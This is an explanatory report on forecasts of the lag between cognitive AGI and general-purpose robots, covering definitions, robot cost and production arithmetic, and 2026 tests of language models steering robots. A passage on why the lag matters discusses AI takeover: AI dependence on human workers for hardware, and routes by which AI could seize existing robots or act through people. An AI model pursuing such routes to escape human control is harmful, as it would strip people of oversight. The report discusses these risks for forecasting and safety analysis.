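# Estimates of the lag between cognitive AGI and capable general-purpose robots

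## What cognitive AGI and general-purpose robots are, and why a lag is expected

Cognitive AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. A general-purpose robot is a machine, or a fleet of different machines, that can do most manual tasks without engineers having to redesign it for each one. Many forecasters expect cognitive AGI to come first. The robotics lag is the time from its arrival to some stated milestone in robotics, and published estimates range from about a year to several decades. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, and partly because they measure from different kinds of AI or to different robotics milestones.

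### Cognitive AGI and its neighbours

AGI has no single agreed definition, and some of the older definitions include physical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected several. One from 1997, in a discussion of international security, required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which on a plain reading includes bricklaying and nursing. Google DeepMind's five levels of AGI, from 2023, grade systems only on non-physical tasks. The choice of definition matters more here than in most arguments about AGI, because if AGI must also be able to do all manual work, there can be no lag between AGI and capable robots.

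The remote-worker test avoids the problem. AI passes if it could take over essentially any job done entirely through a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection, and do it as well as a skilled person. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes much the same standard, called the "Turing-AGI Test", in which the computer must carry out a work task as well as a skilled human who has a working computer but no webcam.

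Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a looser definition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He points out that this leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. Because the definition requires matching only most experts at most tasks, a system could meet it and still be unable to do many remote jobs, and so fall short of cognitive AGI.

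Superintelligence is a much higher bar than cognitive AGI, which need only match people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. "Powerful AI", the term preferred by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also demands more than the remote-worker test. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

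Both parts of that description affect the lag. Millions of superhuman engineers could presumably solve the remaining problems of robotics faster than a human-level AI could, so the lag should be shorter when counted from powerful AI than from cognitive AGI. Amodei's definition also includes skill at operating robots, which other forecasters treat as something still to be achieved.

As of December 2026, AI is close to the remote-worker standard but does not meet it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% when the index appeared in late 2025 to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, by mid-2026. In November Anthropic released an upgrade, Fable 5.2, which it says is better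 at coding, reasoning and vision (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mollick calls it "almost" AGI by his looser definition. But when Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two named in the title of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. An earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found that the leading models were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that call for judgment.

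### Robots, controllers and teleoperation

The most familiar working robot is the industrial arm, a jointed limb on a fixed base that carries a welding torch, gripper or other tool. Industrial arms are stronger and more precise than people, but most repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance and need new programming for a new product, so even a very capable arm is not a general-purpose robot. Wheeled manipulators have one or two arms on a rolling base and suit warehouses and other places with flat floors. Humanoids have legs, arms and usually some kind of hand, so they can use stairs, doors and tools made for people. Quadrupeds, which walk on four legs, and drones mostly carry cameras and instruments to places that people would otherwise have to inspect in person. Driverless trucks and excavators are also robots.

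These machines need to be general-purpose only as a fleet, so an excavator that cannot fold a shirt still counts if another machine in the fleet can. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that many early machines may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, and that later ones will be more efficient because they won't have to fit that equipment.

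A robot consists of hardware, including its frame, motors, joints, grippers, sensors and battery, and a controller, the software that reads the sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. If a robot drops a cup, the gripper may be too weak or slippery to hold it, or the software may have miscalculated the cup's position, and an onlooker often cannot tell which. The distinction matters because better software can be sent to every compatible robot in the world overnight, while a better gripper has to be designed, tested and manufactured.

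Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps to distinguish the limits of a robot's body from those of its controller. The operator may use joysticks, a virtual-reality headset or a pair of dummy arms whose movements the robot copies. Bomb-disposal crews have worked this way for decades. Because the operator replaces the controller, a teleoperated robot that loads a dishwasher shows that its body can do the task, but provides no evidence about its software. Failure is harder to interpret, because the operator may be hampered by a poor camera view, a delay in the connection or the lack of any sense of touch. A better interface might fix all of these without any change to the motors. Robotics companies also use teleoperation to collect training data. An operator guides the robot through a task many times, and engineers then train a controller to imitate the recordings.

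The remote-worker test is also ambiguous about teleoperated jobs, such as flying a drone or driving a forklift from another city. If "all remote work" includes these jobs, cognitive AGI can operate machines by definition, and the lag is only the time needed to build suitable machines. If the phrase means office work, controlling machines remains an open problem when cognitive AGI arrives. Forecasters do not always make clear which meaning they intend.

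### Why physical work should come later

The expectation of a lag is older than modern AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test at an adult's level, but nearly impossible to make one see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and that people are so good at both that they do not notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is recent and feels hard, but may require little computation.

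Computer work today shows a similar mismatch between what takes people a long time and what is difficult for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index is no lower on projects that take people longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

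Moravec's paradox implies that physical skills are harder to automate than abstract reasoning, but it gives no estimate of the lag in years. Moravec was also describing a period when programmers wrote rules by hand, and controllers that learn from examples might avoid the problem. Current arguments for a lag rely more on the shortage of training data, the delays and difficulties of working in the physical world, and the need to manufacture robots.

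Language models learned from text that people had already written for their own purposes. Forethought notes that office work produces similar records, in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. No comparable archive exists of how hard a plumber turns a wrench. Video helps by showing where the hands go, but it doesn't record the forces they apply. Teleoperation records everything the robot's sensors can pick up, but each hour of data takes about an hour of somebody's time. Simulators could in principle supply unlimited practice, but they still reproduce contact badly, especially with cloth, cable and other things that bend. Cognitive AGI may soon remove this last obstacle, because building a better simulator takes programming and physics, which can both be done remotely.

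Forethought uses "friction" to mean the many ways in which the physical world is less convenient than a computer. A program that fails can restart from a saved copy a second later, and a thousand copies can try a thousand variations at once. When a robot breaks a glass, someone has to sweep up and replace the glass, and sometimes the gripper too. Small error rates therefore matter more for robots. If a job takes 100 separate actions and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it finishes the job on only about 37% of attempts. Errors compound in the same way for software agents, but they can usually undo a step. Thinking faster does not remove the difficulty either. Amodei expects powerful AI to run at many times human speed, but allows that the response time of the physical world may hold it back.

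Manufacturing is another reason to expect a lag. Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies on the same computers, so almost as soon as one AI can do a remote job, millions can. Each robot, however, has to be built. Forethought expects that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid, it will take years to produce millions of them, and adds that a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

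The technologies also improve at different speeds. According to Forethought, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Together, these trends double the AI work available per dollar roughly every eight months. For robot technology, Forethought suggests a doubling every one to four years, a loose range based more on judgment than measurement.

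Scarce data and friction delay when a robot can first do a given job, while manufacturing delays when there are enough robots to do it everywhere. Forecasters can therefore measure the lag by capability, cost or the number of robots at work, and their answers can differ by years depending on the measure.

None of this makes a long lag inevitable. Cognitive AGI would be able to do robotics engineering, with as many copies working at once as the available computers could run. The learning methods behind language models already work on robots, and investors would have a strong incentive to close any remaining gap. Some manual jobs can also be automated before all desk jobs are. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in American cities, while Epoch AI still needs people to plan its research. The claim that there will be a lag means only that machines will take over *most* manual work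 some time after they can do essentially all remote work.

### Why the length matters

A one-year lag would produce a very different economy from a twenty-year lag. During the lag, physical labour would be scarce relative to cognitive labour. AI could design a power station in an afternoon, but people would still have to build it. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all working hours go into physical tasks and that every product needs physical and cognitive work in fixed proportion. If AI did all the cognitive work and everyone it displaced moved into physical work, output could at most double. AI might raise that limit by making manual workers more productive, but removing it would require machines that do the physical work, including building more machines. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth that could follow, and the robotics lag largely determines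 when it could start. Research that needs new physical infrastructure for its experiments might also have to wait for this growth.

The lag also affects how long AI would depend on people. Human workers supply the electricity, spare parts and replacement chips that data centres need. Until robots can do that work, an AI system that lost human cooperation would eventually lose its hardware. For those who worry that AI might seize power, the lag therefore looks like a period of protection. Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best available counterargument to the fear of an AI takeover, but he does not find it reassuring. He says AI could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new ones. It might not need robots at all, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

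## Three ways to measure the lag: capability, cost and number of robots

The robotics lag is the difference between two dates:

L = t(robot milestone) − t(AGI milestone)

Forecasters differ in which milestones they use for the start and end of the lag, so two who agree about every future event can still publish different values of L. L can even be negative if the AI milestone is as demanding as superintelligence, because capable robots might arrive first.

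### Which AI starts the clock

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has several milestones that could mark the start of the lag. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI project's coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats this milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might still be very bad at most other remote jobs.

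The model's "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is much closer to cognitive AGI. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do all of them at once. In the model, superintelligence is more advanced still and must beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional.

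The time between these milestones is uncertain. With one forecaster's settings, superintelligence follows Automated Coder by about a year. Changing only the rate at which AI improves at choosing research directions lengthens the gap to 1.75 years, according to the AI Futures Project. If Automated Coder arrived at the start of 2028 and capable robots at the start of 2032, the lag from Automated Coder would be four years. The lag from superintelligence would be about three years using the one-year estimate, or two and a quarter years using the 1.75-year estimate.

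Some definitions of AGI also include cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) requires AGI to do human work "at a competitive cost". AGI could meet that requirement some time after the first expensive system works in a laboratory, and measuring from the later date would make the lag shorter.

Survey answers can depend a lot on wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the point when all human occupations could be fully automated. Both phrases cover manual work, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects how people respond to the wording of the question rather than a robotics lag.

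### What counts as a capable robot

The capability lag ends when robots have demonstrated that they can do the tasks that make up more than half of all paid hours of physical work. Tasks are weighted by hours because counting them equally would give threading a needle the same weight as driving a lorry. Different robots can do different tasks, but no person may steer them.

Robots' capability is hard to judge from demonstrations, which are easy to stage. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, grades each task on a five-step scale: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. "Validated in lab" means that robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability. This is a sensible threshold for capability, provided the tests include objects and places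 that are new to the robot.

In February 2026 their grades covered the whole scale, from early research to production deployment. Assembling IKEA furniture was at the early research stage, even though the test allowed four times as long as an average human takes. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned the planks and a person screwed them together. Sorting packages on a conveyor belt was graded as validated in the lab, based on an uncut one-hour video of Figure's humanoid robot working with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a human worker. Picking mixed goods in a warehouse had reached production deployment.

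Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, settings and tasks. In most of the demonstrations they reviewed, engineers had tuned the robots to a particular task and setting. Even a hundred such demonstrations would not show that one robot, or even a fleet, could do a new task. Better evidence would be a long, unedited trial in which someone outside the company chose the tasks and every failure was counted.

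A robot could pass such a capability test and still be useless to an employer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost-parity lag ends when a robot does an hour's worth of human physical work for no more than the human wage. An hour's worth means what a person gets done in an hour, so a slow robot has to run for longer to match it:

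Cost = (price ÷ working hours over its life + maintenance + energy + computing + supervision) ÷ speed relative to a human

Maintenance, energy, computing and supervision are costs for each hour the robot runs. Speed is 1 for a robot as fast as a person and one third for a robot that takes three times as long.

Binder gives $20,000 as Tesla's reported target price for its Optimus humanoid. Counting only the purchase price, a $20,000 robot costs $1.67 an hour if it works for 12,000 hours before it wears out. At one third of human speed, that becomes $5 for an hour's worth of human work. If the robot lasts only 1,000 hours, the figures are $20 and $60. The average American production worker in manufacturing earned $30.27 an hour in June 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in Live in the Future's *BMW Is Paying $25 an Hour for a Robot* (2026). At one third of human speed,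 the robot would therefore do an hour's worth of human work for about a sixth of that wage if it lasts 12,000 hours, or about twice the wage if it lasts 1,000.

Published estimates assume very different working lives for robots. Todd's rough calculations in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) assume that a $10,000 robot runs day and night for three years, or about 26,000 hours, at a cost of $0.40 an hour. *How much will robots cost in the future?*, from the think tank RethinkX, assumes that a robot at the same price works 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours, at roughly $0.25 an hour. The roboticist Benjie Holson, writing on the blog General Robots in 2024, assumed three years of six eight-hour shifts a week, or only about 7,500 hours. None of these assumptions rests on the service record of a working fleet.

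A robot's hourly cost also depends on how much the customer uses it. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. A family that uses it for an hour a day pays about $16 an hour, while a business that could use it for 20 hours a day would pay less than a dollar. A cost of $20,000 is also not typical yet. Fortune cites Bank of America estimates that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and that Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to produce.

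The other terms can outweigh the purchase price. Todd puts annual maintenance at a third of the robot's purchase price. A reader replying to *How quickly could robots scale up?* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American driver. Scaling ordinary car maintenance to that mileage gives an annual cost of about 220% of the purchase price. For a $20,000 robot working 20 hours a day, maintenance would cost about $0.90 an hour under the first assumption and $6 under the second. The comparison with cars is imperfect, but a robot has many more joints that can wear out.

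Electricity adds little to the cost of running a robot, only three cents an hour by Todd's figure, but computing could matter. Todd estimated that running a robot on OpenAI's most expensive model of the time would cost up to $10 an hour, and expected that to fall about threefold a year, which would put it near $1 by now. A robot that always needed the newest model would not get the full benefit of that fall. Some robots carry their own chips instead, and SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think?* notes that the manufacturer then pays for the computing up front in every unit. The robot's price should already cover those chips, so adding an hourly charge for them would count them twice.

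The cost of supervision depends on how often robots get stuck. Holson assumed that one remote operator, paid $50,000 a year, could supervise 50 robots, and that each robot would also need about $1,000 a year of on-site labor. This adds $0.80 an hour to the cost of each robot. If the operator could supervise only five robots, it would add about $4.40 an hour.

The table puts these figures together for a $20,000 robot that lasts 12,000 hours.

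| Cost per hour of running | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Maintenance | $0.90 | $6.03 |
| Energy | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | included in price | $10.00 |
| Supervision | $0.80 | $4.41 |
| **Total** | **$3.40** | **$22.14** |
| **Total at one third of human speed** | **$10.20** | **$66.42** |

A slower robot costs more per task, which is why Holson regards speed as the number that start-ups should watch. He gave the example of a $60,000 robot that cost $26,000 a year to own and run. If it worked as fast as a person, it would replace $75,000 of labour a year. If it was three times slower and idle for 15% of the time because it could not switch between jobs, its work would be worth about $21,000 a year, less than it cost. On his figures, and with the same idle time, the robot breaks even at about 41% of human speed.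 Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, or 10% to 33% of human speed. They do not think this is the main obstacle to deployment, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours spread the purchase price over more work each year, but they don't reduce the cost of an hour's work if the machine wears out after a fixed number of hours.

The date of cost parity depends on the country and the job. A robot that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than an American factory worker but more expensive than a worker who earns $5 an hour. Robots may also reach parity in warehouses years before they do in plumbing. Anyone claiming cost parity therefore has to specify the jobs and the country. The best evidence would be customers renewing their contracts at an unsubsidised price. Some employers may switch a little before the hourly cost of a robot falls to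 the wage, because they also pay for a worker's taxes, insurance and management.

### When enough robots are at work

The deployment lag ends when enough robots are working to matter to the whole economy. This is the vaguest milestone, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as a tenth of all physical work. Todd notes that billions of people do physical jobs. If we assume only one billion for simplicity, a tenth of their work equals the work of 100 million people. A robot that runs 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about 47 human hours of work a week, a little more than one full-time worker, so reaching the threshold would take somewhat under 100 million robots.

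Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They think production could plausibly reach five to ten million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. Even at ten million a year, supplying 100 million robots would take a decade if none wore out. If each robot lasts 12,000 hours, or about 20 months at 20 hours a day, that rate of production could sustain a fleet of at most about 16 million. A short working life therefore delays deployment as well as cost parity. Other kinds of robot would help, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

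Shipments are poor evidence of deployment. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids sold today go to research or marketing, because they can do little useful work. Hours of paid work done by robots would be a better measure, if anyone collected the data.

Some definitions combine several milestones. The 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, discusses a forecast that gave "transformative AGI" less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. The essay explains that the forecast was about human-level robots, available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour. This requires capability, low cost and mass production together, so the figure is not a forecast of cognitive AGI.

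### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed a stricter end point in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and chips just to keep running, and to grow it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to hold them. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee, whose median estimate is 50 years, strongly disagrees.

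If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI would not be self-sufficient on the day the people disappeared. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition requires adoption as well as capability, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years.

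It might be hard to tell when the milestone has passed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. One way to track progress would be to map every step in the production of AI and count the people each step needs. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

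That count also gives weaker versions of the milestone, such as when AI will need only a million people, or ten thousand, or one thousand. The milestone also depends on whether those people must be specialists, such as chip-factory engineers, or could be unskilled workers who take instructions from AI through an earpiece. Lee thinks AI could run a society of such unskilled workers a decade or more before robots can do everything a person does at a reasonable cost. But he doubts that a few thousand would be enough, because the work is spread over too many places. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its tasks still needs that person to be there.

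A later essay in Planned Obsolescence measures dependence on human workers by what would happen if they stopped working. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Self-sufficient AI needs slightly more than adequacy in AI production, because the AI population would shrink if unaided machines made new chips more slowly than the old ones failed.

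Self-sufficiency need not come after the other milestones. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* finds that an economy devoted to building more machines has little use for waiters or babysitters, so its robots would not need to be able to do many human jobs. Self-sufficiency might not require cost parity either. Lee accepts that an AI civilisation that needed only a thousand humanoid robots could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

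### Why the delays do not add up

Estimating a deployment lag by adding up the years each remaining step will take usually gives too large a number, because different people can work on different steps at the same time.

Suppose that when cognitive AGI arrives, control software needs three more years of work and a durable robot body needs two. Building factories for that body takes another two years, and expanding production takes two more once both the factories and the software are ready. Done one after another, these steps would take nine years. But engineers can design the body and build the factories while others improve the software. The body and factories take four years, a year longer than the software, and the expansion brings the total to six. If the body is already finished when AGI arrives, the total falls to five. Expansion then has to wait for the software, so building the factories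 faster would save no time.

Denain and Rivière describe this kind of overlap in manufacturing. Most factory jobs would not require advanced skills, so workers could train during the year or so that construction takes, while suppliers of high-precision gears expanded their own plants. Cotra likewise assumes in her ten-year forecast that companies will automate physical and software work in parallel. Early deployment can also improve capability, because working robots generate data for training better controllers.

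Overlap is risky, though, because a company that builds a factory before the software works may end up with a factory for the wrong robot. Some problems also appear only after machines have been in use for a while. Lee visited Starship, a company that makes pavement delivery robots, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back, but admits he doesn't know exactly why.

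### Why median dates cannot be subtracted

Forecasters often publish a median date for AGI and another for capable robots. Subtracting one from the other looks like an easy way to find the lag, but it can give the wrong answer even when both medians are correct. Imagine a forecaster who thinks three futures are equally likely:

| | AGI | Capable robots | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
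| World B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| World C | 2040 | 2043 | 3 years |

The median date is 2030 for AGI and 2036 for robots, six years apart. But the median lag is three years, and none of the three worlds has a six-year lag. Subtracting the median dates gives the wrong lag because the AGI date comes from World B and the robot date from World A.

Means do not have this problem. In the example, the mean lag is four years, the same as the gap between the mean dates. But forecasters rarely publish means, and a mean date does not exist for anyone who thinks the event may never happen. Lee, for instance, gives a 10% or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives.

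Calculating the lag from forecast dates for AGI and robots requires knowing how the two dates are related. The AI Futures Project's simulations suggest that early arrival and rapid progress tend to go together. AI's acceleration of its own research compounds at least as fast as in the group's earlier AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027. Such rapid progress would presumably help robotics too, which would shorten the lag. But early AGI would also leave robot makers fewer years to improve their machines before AGI arrives, which would lengthen it. Separate median dates for AGI and robots can't show which effect is larger, so forecasters have to estimate the lag directly or say when robots would arrive if AGI came in a particular year.

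## Whether an AI that can do remote work could also control robots

The lag between cognitive AGI and capable general-purpose robots depends partly on whether the AI could operate robots straight away. If it could, any delay would come from designing and building the machines. Otherwise, even if every factory, building site and home already had all the robot bodies it could use, they would stand idle until someone developed better controllers. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, and much new evidence has emerged in 2026.

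### Binder's case for almost no delay

Binder points out that people already do a lot of physical work remotely, such as driving vehicles, running factory equipment and performing surgery through a screen and a set of controls. He counts these jobs as remote work, so cognitive AGI as he defines it could do them too. He accepts that a system that could handle only programming and paperwork is logically possible, but he doubts that AI will develop that way.

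His reason is that remote work, taken as a whole, requires the skills needed to operate a machine: reasoning about space, predicting how objects will behave, controlling things in real time and learning on the job. People with these skills can usually operate a new machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. An AI of similar ability should learn at least as fast. Three thousand hours is about four months for a system that runs around the clock, and its developer could then copy the skill to every robot of the same type.

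Real-time control is the weakest part of this argument. Some remote jobs, such as testing video games, require split-second reactions, but a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter in most office work. An AI could therefore automate 95% of remote jobs, the AI Futures Project's threshold for TED-AI, and still fail at every job that needs fast reactions.

Binder concedes that dexterous work is the hardest case, because it requires rapid, small adjustments of motion and force, and large models respond too slowly to make them. But he expects models to become much faster. He also points out that dexterity consists mostly of very short movements, such as closing a hand around a cup, which could be practised in enormous numbers on a fleet of robot arms or in a simulator.

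Know-how that workers cannot put into words might be another obstacle. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Binder argues, however, that remote jobs also involve plenty of such know-how, so cognitive AGI would have to be good at acquiring it. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the most valuable tasks that require it, because automating them would be profitable.

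### Slow planners and fast controllers

Large models are slow, so engineers usually split the controller in two. A large model interprets the scene and selects the next action, and a smaller, faster one turns that into movement. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag, but other software had to pick the rag up, which turned out to be harder. In 2023 Google researchers trained a model that could already read text and images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced gripper movements directly. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second.

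Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, report that legged robots need about 83 commands a second. The general language models they tested at Anthropic managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command, no model got a collapsed humanoid to its feet. A robot arm bolted to a table can safely wait for instructions, but models controlling one directly completed at most 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove.

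Language models succeeded much more often when a VLA proposed each movement and they only had to accept, change or replace it. But on tasks that the VLA had learned, every language model did worse than the VLA alone, largely because it overruled good moves. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

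Much of the failure came from the models losing track of where things were. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that reported which object lay at a chosen point and how far away it was. When Mythos Preview drove the arm directly, the cursor raised its success rate on a ten-task subset from 6% to 32%. No model could steer a real four-legged robot through a complete loop of the office corridors. One model saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot.

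The split design also reacts badly to surprises. If a cup starts to slip, it will hit the floor before the planner issues another instruction, so the fast controller has to respond without the planner's help. The planner is also usually too large to run on the robot. Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen told Williams that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the connection failed.

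A capable AI might avoid the speed problem by writing or training the fast controller itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to connect to a robot dog's sensors and write programs to steer it, track its position and find a beach ball. On the four tasks that both earlier human teams had finished, Claude took under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team, which had help from an older Claude model. It failed to make the dog push the ball back accurately, and it didn't have to design the low-level controller that moves the legs, which is the harder engineering job. Cognitive AGI would presumably be much better at that job, so a robot could react quickly even if the model itself is slow.

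### General models on robot arms and humanoids

Results improved abruptly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra is a general-purpose model, but it can specify exactly where a gripper should go, and ordinary software then calculates the joint angles. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes tests in which Astra put a red block in a bowl on 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot on only two of 20. When Astra had to steer a walking quadruped directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds.

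The data company Toloka tested Astra on a real two-armed robot (Toropov 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, the cost of ten minutes of an American factory worker's time.

In an Nvidia study, an agent running Astra also beat specialised robotics models, succeeding on 74.8% of simulated handling tasks against their 51.0% (cited in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). O'Shei doubts that simulated scores will hold up in factories, where delays and dropped connections matter.

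The most detailed test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in late November 2026. Each model got five practice runs at a task with a simulated humanoid, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest version, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over the ten tasks. It never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put only five dishes in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

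These results are fairly consistent with Binder's argument for tasks where the hard part is working out what to do and reaching the right place. They give it much less support for tasks that involve cloth, awkward grasps or tight fits. Fitting the part on the conveyor is an exception, but practice in a simulator is much more forgiving than work in a real factory.

An AI can fail at navigation even when the robot doesn't need to grasp anything. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* split the task of finding and following a person indoors with a drone into five parts. On four of them, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat software written by a team of people and AI. It fell short on the fifth, building an accurate 3D model of the office, and when it flew the real drone, it steered into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Models' average results also trailed their best ones by about six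 months, so a model's best run is a poor guide to what it can do reliably.

OpenAI seems convinced that general AI models can also control robots. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company has moved its robotics researchers into its main research group because its general models can now be applied directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". The reorganisation is weaker evidence than the test results, because the company is also under pressure to cut costs, which may have contributed to the decision.

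### What specialised robots could do

Most robotics companies still train models on recordings of people operating robots. Rivière and Denain collected the best results they could find as of February 2026:

| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About five times slower than a person |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 24-hour run with one type of item, at 60% of human speed |
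| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | Five times slower; no test on new shoes |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, as claimed by the manufacturer | In a factory, at human speed |
| Handling goods in warehouses | Over 99% | Surroundings designed for the robot |

Robots are highly reliable when the job barely changes. They are far less capable at cooking, which varies widely. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a pasta dish or a salad, or learned a new recipe from a few examples. Moving around is easier for robots than handling things, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

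Newer robot models handle unfamiliar tasks better. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes the work of Generalist, a company that has collected more than 500,000 hours of data on physical tasks. Its GEN-1 model, released in April, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana, without having been trained to. But Generalist says a short demonstration mostly elicits skills the model already almost has.

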